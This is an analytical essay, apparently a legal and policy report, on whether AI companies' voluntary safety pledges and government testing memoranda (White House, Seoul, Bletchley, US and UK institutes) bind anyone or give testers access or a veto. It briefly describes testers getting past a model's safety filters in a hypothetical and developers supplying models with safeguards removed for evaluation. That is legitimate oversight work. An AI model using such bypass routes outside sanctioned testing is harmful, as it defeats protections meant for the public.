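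In the same February revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for that situation. Anthropic now recommends in the policy that third parties decide, for all relevant developers, which safety arguments are good enough. So at least one signatory thinks companies should not make the final decision on this question, which the Seoul text leaves to them.

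A signatory's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Home governments may become involved in a company's decisions at three points, each qualified by the words "as appropriate". When a company assesses risk, it should consider the results of outside evaluations, which may include its home government's. It should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including the home government. It should share with that government some of the details that it keeps from the public. The thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined, but this matters only if such an agreement contains something relevant.

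The text does not give governments a right of access. A company can consider a government's test results only if the government has tested the model, and the text does not oblige the company to allow testing. Governments may give "input" on a threshold, but the company does not need their approval. If a ministry told a developer that its biological threshold was far too high, the developer could still leave the threshold unchanged.

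Britain co-hosted the summit and had the best-funded testing institute, but under this definition it is the home government of almost none of the signatories, because their headquarters are elsewhere. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, is the US government. The possible exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The British press release lists it alongside Google, but the commitments themselves name only "Google". The UK institute can still be one of the "independent third-party evaluators" or "trusted actors" that the text mentions.

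### The two pledges on the checklist

| Question | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Sixteen companies, which separate announcements identify by brand name | Twenty organisations, which the published text lists by brand name |
| To whom? | No named person or body | No named person or body, though home governments may give input and receive information |
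| In what verbs? | "Commit", often followed by "developing", "advancing" or "work toward" | "Undertake", "will" and "commit", with "should" for most dealings with governments |
| In exchange for what? | Nothing | Nothing |
| With what remedy? | None in the text | None in the text, but companies will explain changes of approach in public |

The archived White House text contains no company names or signatures. Readers have to learn who accepted it from press announcements, which give brands such as "Google" and "Meta" without identifying a legal entity. A court could probably work out which companies were meant, so this would not be the main obstacle to a claim, but it suggests that the drafters were not writing for a court.

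The Biden administration did not promise to delay regulation in return for the companies' pledges. When it announced them, it also said that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The text of the pledges describes them as a first step towards "binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last only until such rules arrived. A meeting with the president, goodwill and favourable publicity may have been good business reasons to take part, but they are not consideration unless the parties exchanged them for the promises.

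Breaches of a commitment to work "toward" something are also hard to prove. A company that attends two meetings of a standards forum has arguably worked toward information sharing, and a developer that has consulted one independent biologist can claim that its red-teaming draws on independent experts. The Seoul text is more demanding, because a company has to write down its thresholds and explain them. Critics can then compare the company's conduct with its public framework.

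After the July 2023 announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce the White House pledges. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises outside safety testing but never carries it out may be deceiving its customers. Another firm, DWT, was more cautious in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). It expected binding rules to take time and thought the pledges would provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

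The FTC argument is sound, but it would do little for a government tester. The agency would struggle to show that a company had misled people with so vague a promise, and a successful case would correct the misleading claim without giving an institute access to the next model. The FTC has also become less inclined to pursue AI companies. It reopened a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, and set aside an order that had barred the company from offering a tool for generating customer reviews (Holland & Knight, 2026). The agency concluded that the original complaint did not support a violation and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation. Rytr had not broken a safety pledge, so the decision does not rule out a case against a company that has, but developers have less reason to fear one than they did in 2023.

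### The promise not to deploy

In the Seoul text, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they cannot apply mitigations that keep risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a "strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks".

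The wording supports this reading. The sentence names a definite act without "intend" or "as appropriate", which is more than the White House companies offered. It also covers development, so a company might have to stop work on a dangerous model long before any planned release. And since each signatory must publish its thresholds, outsiders can compare the promise with what the company later does. Companies have therefore at least promised to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

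But every condition in the promise depends on the developer's own judgement. Suppose an American developer sets its threshold at giving novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its new model has the necessary knowledge, so the company adds filters that block dangerous questions. The UK institute tests the model by agreement, and its experts get past the filters in six hours. They tell the company that the safeguards are inadequate and that it should postpone the launch.

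The developer should consider this result "as appropriate". It might reply that a novice could not do in six months what the institute's experts did in six hours, so the remaining risk is below its threshold. That reply could be self-serving, but it could also be correct, because a test by experts is only indirect evidence about novices. The Seoul text does not appoint anyone to settle the disagreement. If the developer sincerely concludes that the risk is low enough, it can release the model on schedule without breaking its promise, and the text gives the institute no further step to take.

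As the developer's home government, the US government would be in a slightly better position than the British one. It could have commented on the threshold earlier and might have received a fuller account of the company's own tests. It still could not declare the threshold crossed. The signatories did not agree to accept a government's finding over their own, and no clause requires a company to wait for officials to finish their work.

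The signatories also stated that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve as the science did, and that they would publish updates with their reasons. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may change even that promise, provided it publishes its reasons. Others would answer that the clause was meant for changes of method, not for abandoning the central promise. The text supports either argument, and there is no tribunal to decide between them.

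The clearest breach would be for a developer to release a model even though it had found the risk above its threshold and had no safeguard that would reduce it. The best evidence would probably be internal, such as a risk assessment that the company had overruled. An employee might leak it, and the publicity could seriously damage the company. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment had increased the damage its reputation would suffer if it released a model without adequate safeguards, although they had already thought the company unlikely to pause. A regulator might also treat the published promise as deceptive. Neither bad publicity nor a deception claim gives the government a right to stop the release, and both would probably come only after the model was public.

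In the same statement, Bengio added that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about mandatory commitments for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Williams and Freund note that the frameworks that followed served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Any legal duties come from those laws, which can bind a developer whether or not it took part in Seoul.

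## What governments and companies agreed on testing at Bletchley

The Bletchley statement on safety testing dates from 2 November 2023, between the White House and Seoul pledges. Unlike them, it lists both governments and companies as participants. The published text is much weaker than British ministers suggested when they presented it as an agreement to test new models before release. People also often confuse it with a different document from the same summit.

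### Two documents from one summit

The better-known document is the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union, but no companies. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The countries describe the risks of frontier AI and "resolve" to cooperate on research and policy. They say developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety tests. The countries also want better tools for such tests. But the Declaration doesn't arrange any testing, appoint a tester or call on any company to submit a model.

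In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that every nation represented had signed the Declaration. The published text lists "countries represented" but has no signatures, and the UK government describes it on its web page as "agreed by countries attending". Signatures would probably have made no legal difference. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, told MPs a week later that the Declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

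The testing statement came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Its text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one. Seven of the nine had made the White House commitments in July, and the British had added Mistral and xAI.

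China took part in a separate meeting of ministers that day but not in the session on testing. Clifford denied there had been a disagreement. He said the British had always planned to limit the session to "like-minded" countries because the tests would be intrusive and Britain had no broad security cooperation with China. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

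Press reports soon treated the two documents as one. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) attributed the agreement on testing to 27 governments, far more than had attended the session. The law firm Bird & Bird correctly counted ten countries in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, but wrote that they and the companies had signed the paper, which has no signatures either. The Declaration does not mention OpenAI, so readers cannot use it to find out what the company promised.

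### A chair's record of a session

The full title of the testing document is "Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", and the UK government headed the PDF version "Statement by the Chair". The United Kingdom chaired the summit, so the statement is formally a British record of one session. It is written as one, with the chair reporting in the third person what "the participants" recognised, acknowledged and welcomed. In the Declaration, the countries use the first person ("we affirm", "we resolve"), as is normal in a joint declaration.

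The participants may still have approved the wording. Clifford told MPs that all nine companies had "signed up", and it would have been reckless for the British to attribute views to the US government without checking them. But approving a chair's summary is a smaller step than signing a joint text. The document does not identify who represented each company, or state that they had authority to commit the company.

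Britain is more closely tied to the testing statement than the other participants are. When the UK government published summaries of the first day's roundtables, it noted that it was publishing them as chair and that the summaries were not government policy, but the testing statement has no such note. The statement also records a definite British action, the launch of the UK institute, whose first milestone was to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models.

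### What the participants undertook to do

In the statement's opening sentence, the leaders of the governments and companies "have recognised the importance of bringing together" governments and developers to collaborate on testing. They then "announced a shared objective" of supporting public trust in AI safety and "acknowledged" a list of points about who is responsible for what, but the word "agree" does not appear in the statement.

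Most of the statement's sentences about future action concern governments. They "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing capability. They "will plan to collaborate" with each other and to share results with other countries where a model will be available, if they can do so safely. They will also plan to develop best practices, "explore" staff exchanges and "work towards" shared methods. A government could draw up such a plan, drop it for lack of money, and still have done what the statement describes.

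The companies commit to even less. The text does not require them to provide a model to anyone, and the word "access" does not appear in it. Developers "have responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing risks, but these are their own tests, which they were already running. As participants, they also share an "ambition" to work together to implement the session's outcomes. Those outcomes include outside evaluation before release, so a company that refused all outside testing would act against a principle it had acknowledged, but it could refuse a particular test of a particular model without contradicting the text.

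The statement covers "new models", "the next generation" of models and "frontier AI models", but doesn't list them or set a threshold. The Declaration it builds on defines frontier AI much as the Seoul text later did, but also includes some narrower systems that could cause harm. Axios noted at the time that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. The statement also covers a wide range of risks, namely risks to national security and the safety of the population, and significant harms to society.

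Responsibility for safety is "shared". Developers test their models and fix weaknesses, while companies and individuals who use the models must use them safely. Governments are responsible for the overall framework, and they recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". That wording covers both running an evaluation and encouraging a developer to hire a private laboratory.

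The governments' role also applies to models "developed within their countries". For OpenAI and Anthropic, this points first to the United States, although Britain had built an institute to test their models. Britain's role rests on two weaker passages. One provides for governments to work, as appropriate, with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The other preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens where a model is in use, but gives them no powers beyond those they already had under their own laws.

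### What ministers said about it

Sunak called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He was right about the timing, since the statement refers three times to assessing models before deployment. His summary was also fairly cautious, because governments and companies can work together on testing without owing each other any duty. He went further than the statement when he welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which the statement does not contain.

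He also described a stricter first milestone for the UK institute than the one in the statement. Under the statement, the institute must have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of them due for release in 2024. He said in the speech that it would be ready to assess those models before they were deployed. The institute could meet the statement's target by testing a model a month after the model's launch.

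The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, describes the agreement in still stronger terms. It says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release. It also says that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models and committed to let the UK institute test before deployment. The summary cites the testing statement as setting out the plan, but that statement does not contain the companies' commitments. On 9 November the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the House of Commons that Britain had secured agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called it a game changer, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

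Clifford made the most specific claim when an MP asked whether developers had agreed to provide full access to their models. He replied that the second day's statement showed they had agreed to access for testing against extreme national-security risks. No such agreement appears in the statement. Clifford was probably thinking of separate access agreements, which officials were still negotiating. He told the same committee that three leading developers had promised access over the summer, but that the detailed terms were not yet settled. The agreements were "very complex documents", he said, because of commercial secrets and security. Britain was asking for access in the form the public would have, not for the model weights, and the companies would not log what the testers typed or use it in later models.

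The ministers may therefore have been describing a real understanding with some companies but attributing it to the wrong document. That would excuse their speeches, but it does not make the statement any stronger, and the public could not check the terms of an unpublished access agreement. The mistake persisted in April 2024, when developers were reportedly slow to give the institute access. The MP Greg Clark asked Donelan whether the institute had seen the companies' forthcoming models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and she replied that it was testing models before and after deployment in line with that agreement (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

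Other governments were less enthusiastic. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes Germany as saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute. Australia's deputy prime minister warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. Later that month, a British minister, Viscount Camrose, told a House of Lords committee that the institute's international work had so far been mainly with the United States and Singapore. Both countries had shown "an immediate willingness to proceed" at the summit, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

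### No exchange, no defined access and no remedy

The Bletchley statement does worse than the later Seoul pledge on the checklist used for the other documents. Its participants are listed as countries and brand names, and their acknowledgements are addressed to nobody. They express opinions and plans. The two sides do not exchange promises, since governments do not offer to invest in testing on condition that developers hand over models, and developers do not offer models in return for the results. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, but an outsider could not identify a date on which a company would have broken the Bletchley statement.

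The Bletchley agreement has no terms on access. It sets no notice period before a launch and no minimum time for tests, and it does not specify whether testers would see a model with its safeguards removed. It also contains no remedy and no procedure for leaving. Clifford called it "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and said that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". In the Commons debate, Labour's Matt Rodda asked Donelan whether any mechanism would stop a company from ceasing to cooperate. She did not name one, but answered that a law would have taken about a year, while the next models were due within six months.

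According to the Chair's Summary, several participants suggested eventually putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing. The Summary also records a suggestion that some models should have to pass through "gates" and be presumed dangerous until proved safe. A government that controlled such a gate could have delayed a model. The participants left both ideas for later summits.

### Why the statement is not a treaty

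A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that they intend to be binding under international law. Companies cannot be parties to one. The International Court of Justice considered this point in 1952, after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that Iran's agreement with the company was in effect a treaty with Britain. The court disagreed because the agreement was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and Britain was not a party to it. Likewise, Anthropic and Meta did not take on any treaty obligations at Bletchley.

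The governments could still have made a treaty among themselves, even in a document titled "Chair's Statement". In 1994 the same court held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one, but he had signed the minutes, and they listed commitments that the two states in dispute had accepted as well as recording the discussion. In a 1978 case, the court considered an unsigned communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey. It based its decision on the wording and the circumstances rather than the document's form, and found no commitment to bring their dispute to court.

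The Bletchley statement is much closer to the Greek and Turkish communiqué. It is unsigned, and "plan", "explore" and "work towards" are not the language of legal commitment. Governments choose such words deliberately. Australia was one of the participants, and its foreign ministry (DFAT) publishes a drafting table in *Australia's Practice for Concluding Less-than-Treaty Status Instruments*. The table lists "parties" and "shall" for treaties, and "participants" and "will" for non-binding documents such as joint statements. The governments at Bletchley were "participants" who "will plan to" act, which is weaker than the table's standard wording for a non-binding promise.

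The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recognises that a document of this kind may still carry "significant moral or political weight". Mathias Forteau, who is studying the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, pointed out in a UN report that such documents may also have some legal effects. For example, a court might use one to interpret a treaty. The commission is still working out the rules, and the chair of its drafting committee presented five draft conclusions in June (Fife, 2026). Any legal effects would mainly concern relations between states, so they would give a testing institute little help against a developer.

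Even a treaty on testing would not by itself have obliged a developer in Britain to hand over a model, because treaties do not change domestic law there until Parliament legislates. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak said at his closing press conference that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", but that governments first needed evidence from testing. By October 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2025) still described this work as "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

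## The US institute's memoranda of understanding with developers

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding on testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first agreements of their kind between the US government and AI developers. Neither side has published them, so the announcement is still the main evidence of what they contain.

### What the government announced in 2024

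According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST expected the agreements to allow joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

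The word "framework" in NIST's press announcement can be read in two ways. Each company may have promised to hand over every major new model, with the memorandum setting out the procedure. Or the company may have promised nothing about any particular model, and the memorandum only settles how access will work when the company offers it. Withholding a major model would break the agreement only on the first reading. NIST's wording is too loose to show which reading is right.

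NIST wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to the companies. It did not say what they would do with the feedback, or that they had to follow it or wait for it before a launch.

NIST also presented the evaluations as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and the White House commitments of 2023. Trump revoked the order less than five months later, but the testing continued. In September 2025 NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from work by the US and UK institutes. The parties giving this account all had reason to present the work as a success, but it is still fairly good evidence that an agreement can change a product whether or not anyone could enforce it.

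### What reporters and executives added

The description of the memoranda as "non-legally binding" comes from the press, not from NIST's announcement. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, used the phrase in an aside explaining what a memorandum of understanding is, without attributing it to an official or citing a clause. She also contrasted the memoranda with SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that state legislators passed that week and the governor later vetoed. She noted that companies would have faced penalties for violating the bill, but not for departing from a voluntary memorandum.

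Jackson is probably right about these memoranda, but her general definition is unreliable. A company that treated army patients at Fort Knox also had memoranda of understanding, and the judges found that those memoranda had every element of a contract.

Executives described the access in slightly different terms from NIST. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", without limiting this to "major" models, in a statement that SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reproduces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Jackson that the institute would test the company's models "before widespread deployment". Under Clark's wording, a company could give a new model to a few hundred chosen customers first and still have the institute test it in time. NIST's phrase, "public release", would also allow this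 unless the memoranda define it. Both executives' statements were brief and made for publicity, so they are weak evidence of what the companies signed.

FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says the new agreements "go deeper" than the earlier White House commitments because they allow the government to review models. That is a fair description of what the agreements cover, but it does not settle whether they bind, because a company can be just as free to abandon a detailed arrangement as a vague one.

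### The terms that are not public

No copy of a memorandum released under the Freedom of Information Act appears to be in circulation. One may still exist in a court file or in the papers of a congressional committee. The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, so even a released copy might lack the most useful clauses. As things stand, the public does not know:

- whether the memoranda disclaim legal force, and whether any clause is an exception;
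- what counts as a "major new model", and whether the term covers a model that the company uses only internally;
- how long before release the institute must receive a model, and how long it may keep testing;
- what form the access takes, and who pays for the computing;
- what each side must keep secret, and whether the company can object before the institute publishes results;
- how long the memoranda last and how either side can leave;
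- what happens if one side does not do what it said it would.

Three common conclusions about the memoranda are therefore inferences: that they are not binding, that a company could withhold a model without legal consequences, and that the institute cannot stop a release.

There is strong evidence that the first two memoranda do not bind. NIST says the institute makes "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators, though "voluntary" may mean only that nobody has to sign. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute, expressly disclaimed legal force in its 2024 memorandum with the Energy Department on AI testing, so its lawyers were using such wording at about the same time. The memoranda that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made with other governments all disclaim legal force too. It would be surprising if the companies had accepted enforceable duties to hand over their most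 valuable products in the American memoranda and nobody had mentioned it.

The evidence that the institute has no veto is even stronger. A veto would have been the most important term in either memorandum, and NIST would have had strong reason to announce it. In May 2026, Axios noted reports that the White House was considering "pre-clearance of new models" as a possible change of policy. There is no sign that officials already had a veto over some companies' models and were considering extending it to others.

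Confidentiality commitments are more likely to be binding than the others. A developer that gives the government access to an unreleased model risks exposing trade secrets, and its lawyers would normally want an enforceable promise to protect them. That promise could be in a binding clause of the memorandum or in a separate non-disclosure agreement.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, covers evaluations before release, assessments after release and "targeted research". It explains the testing in more detail than the 2024 release, but it doesn't include any of the agreements' clauses either.

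Developers "frequently" give the institute versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. A finished product normally refuses to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so testing only that version may teach testers more about its refusals than its abilities. With the safeguards removed, testers can find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole its weights. The word "frequently" suggests a common practice rather than a duty that applies to every model.

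Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. They regularly give feedback through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that the institute leads. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret. A nuclear specialist, for example, cannot type classified design details into a commercial chatbot to see whether the model would correct them.

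NIST added that the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility is useful for testers, since a list of tests from 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. It also makes the agreements harder to enforce, because courts need terms definite enough to show a breach, and a breach is hard to show when the parties can decide later which models to test and how.

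By the time of the announcement, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. NIST's total covered assessments after release and other research as well as tests before release. NIST did not publish a breakdown by company, so outsiders cannot work out what share of their major models Anthropic and OpenAI had provided.

By then the parties had also renegotiated the two older memoranda. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place or which clauses it changed.

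The two announcements give some idea of how the purpose changed. In 2024 NIST described research on "safety risks" and advice on safety improvements. In 2026 it emphasised national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, and did not use the word "safety". A study of whether a model discriminates against job applicants would have fitted the earlier description quite well but would be hard to justify under the later one. The 2026 announcement also does not mention the British institute, which was to help with feedback in 2024, though it may well still be involved, since Microsoft announced an agreement with the UK institute alongside its American one.

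The changes to the documents could be large or trivial. The parties may have rewritten the list of risks and left the terms on access alone, or they may have added classified testing and longer access before launch. The government and two companies were able to revise the terms in private and tell the public afterwards in half a sentence. That is normal for a memorandum between two parties, but it means a description of the 2024 documents may no longer be accurate.

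### Meta and the question of later signatories

After May, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its most capable models for security review. The Trump administration had been pressing the company by email to do so, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on New York Times reporting. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) covered the same pressure on 24 June, and its headline suggested that Meta was close to signing. There seem to be no later reports that it has signed.

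It is not entirely clear which agreement Meta was considering. Stanciuc links the reviews to Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three weeks earlier, but also cites Meta's rivals that had agreements with the institute as examples of companies that had already joined. The two arrangements overlap in purpose, and reporters often treat them as one programme.

Meta signed the White House accord in September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, so it is no substitute for an agreement with the institute.

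Meta's case is also evidence that the system is voluntary. The company stayed out for nearly two years after Anthropic and OpenAI signed, and the government's known response was to write to it. Officials would not have needed to persuade Meta if they could have required it to submit its models. Still, Stanciuc calls the reviews "voluntary, at least in name", and a request from the White House is certainly harder to ignore than one from a university.

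### Are any of them research contracts?

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract, so it matters whether any of these documents is a CRADA under another name. It is fairly clear that the first two developers' documents are not, because NIST called the 2024 versions memoranda of understanding and the spokesperson used the same term for the updated ones.

NIST calls the three documents of May 2026 only "agreements". They are probably memoranda too, because NIST presented them as building on the earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) also supports this reading. It was published on 27 March, less than six weeks before the May agreements, and announced a contract with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to let an evaluator test a model even when the model, the data or the test questions have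 to stay secret. NIST put the word "CRADA" in that headline, so it would probably have used the word again in May if the institute had signed CRADAs with three of the world's largest AI developers.

This is an argument from silence, and there is some evidence against it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work that would suit a CRADA quite well. Microsoft and NIST are to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, building on tools that Microsoft's testers made for detecting compromised models. Partners who create something together usually want to settle who owns it, and a memorandum without legal force cannot do that reliably. Microsoft does not name the type of agreement or mention intellectual property. The parties could have a memorandum for testing and a separate contract for the joint research.

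Some developers do have a contract with NIST on another subject. Jackson lists Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as members of the institute's consortium in 2024, and NIST requires selected participants to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Meta had therefore presumably signed an enforceable agreement with NIST, the institute's parent agency, while declining to let the institute test its models.

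### The published British memoranda

The American texts are unavailable, so the closest published documents are the memoranda that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed with three of the same companies in 2025. Australia signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026.

| Memorandum | Legal status | Cost | Duration | Terms on testing or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
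| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | No clause | No clause | Continued research with the UK institute on capabilities and security risks |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | No clause | No clause | Cooperation that "may include" a new information-sharing programme |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | No "financial commitments" | 36 months from the last signature | "Priority technical access" for the UK institute |
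| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | "not intended to have legal effect" | No clause | No clause | "Technical exchanges" with Australia's AI Safety Institute |

The UK government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly about economic policy, with a few lines on testing in each. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the first subject of cooperation is how AI could help citizens find government information and use public services. The parties also want to explore scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. The government and OpenAI planned to look at data-centre sites, which the government calls AI Growth Zones, and at uses of AI in justice, defence and education.

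The agreement with Google is the most detailed. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and seek to develop another based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to its research tools. On security, Google is to give the UK institute access to its frontier models and exchange information with it about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging risks.

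A government has a conflict of interest when it tests the products of a company it also hopes to buy from. The memorandum with Google addresses part of this conflict by stating that participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts, and that neither side is obliged to make a commercial deal. The older memoranda have a shorter clause on procurement. These terms do not protect the testers from a minister who would rather not upset an important investor, but they do prevent the company from claiming that its cooperation earned it favourable treatment.

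The British texts are relevant to the American ones because they suggest that these developers are used to signing memoranda that expressly have no legal force. The Australian Government (2026) served the same purpose in different words, calling its memorandum a "statement of intent". The four documents are consistent on this point over fourteen months, and they cover three of the five companies with American agreements: Anthropic (twice), OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

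The British memoranda are much less useful as a guide to the detailed terms of testing, because British testing began before them. In August 2024, six months before Anthropic's memorandum with DSIT, Clark mentioned that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, according to the company's announcement *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to existing partnerships with the institute. The detailed terms must be elsewhere, probably in the complex access agreements that Matt Clifford described to MPs after the Bletchley summit. Those agreements are the true British equivalents of the American memoranda, and they are also unpublished.

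All three British texts also state that they are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not alter any contract the parties have or may make. Google could therefore have enforceable obligations to the UK institute outside the published memorandum. The wording does not prove that a binding testing agreement exists, because lawyers often include it as a precaution. On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google, Isaac and Larter announced a "new Memorandum of Understanding" with the institute, focused on research. It is unclear whether they meant the DSIT document or a second one.

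The British and American agreements also differ in law and setting. A cabinet minister signed the British memoranda with Anthropic and Google as part of a national economic plan, while a small technical office made the American agreements to test models. The American documents may well be longer and more precise on access, and some of their clauses may be binding. Two of the British texts have no duration clause, but that does not show whether the American ones have an end date.

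### The checklist

Much of the checklist has to stay blank for the American memoranda, but enough is public to show how they differ from a pledge.

NIST identifies the companies by brand name, as the White House did in 2023. The legal entity may matter because OpenAI has reorganised its corporate structure since August 2024, and it is not obvious which OpenAI company is now party to the updated document. The public also does not know who signed for the United States, which could matter if the parties meant a confidentiality clause to be binding.

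The developer and the institute address the statements in a memorandum to each other. The developer tells the institute that it will work with it, whereas the White House and Seoul pledges have no addressee. If a memorandum were binding, it would therefore be clear who could sue.

The verbs in NIST's press releases are the weakest part of the evidence, because press officers chose them. In 2024 NIST wrote that the agreements "establish", "enable" and "build on" other work. In 2026 it wrote that the institute "will conduct" evaluations, which sounds firmer but describes the institute's own work. NIST did not write in either release that a company "shall" or "must" provide a model.

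Under the memoranda, the developer gives the institute access to its model, and the institute evaluates it using expertise the company may be unable to get elsewhere. Microsoft describes the necessary national-security expertise as "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. A court could easily find consideration in this exchange, unlike in the pledges. So if the memoranda are unenforceable, the likely reasons are a disclaimer or terms too vague for a court to apply.

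NIST has not announced any remedy. A dissatisfied party can presumably complain, negotiate or stop cooperating. The threat to stop gives the developer more leverage than the institute, because the institute cannot get the unreleased model from anyone else.

### What a memorandum adds to a pledge

Even a memorandum with no legal force has practical advantages over the White House and Seoul pledges. A developer that has promised only to use independent experts might have a model ready to release in three weeks. If it decides to involve the US institute, the two sides must first agree on who may use the model, on whose computers, with which safeguards, and who may see the results. Negotiating the secrecy terms alone could easily take three weeks. With a memorandum in place, much of that work is already done, and the testers can start soon after the company makes the model available.

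The memorandum also names the US institute as the tester, so a company cannot present a private consultancy's work as cooperation with the institute. The institute's staff will know if a major model is released without their testing it. They may not be able to act on this in court, but they can ask the company for an explanation, which a member of the public who has read the Seoul text cannot demand.

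Confidentiality terms probably most affect what a developer is willing to share. In a private arrangement, developers can give the government a model without safeguards and findings that are too sensitive for their public reports. Testing in classified settings also needs an agreement of some kind, because officials may hold relevant intelligence that they can discuss only with company staff who have security clearance.

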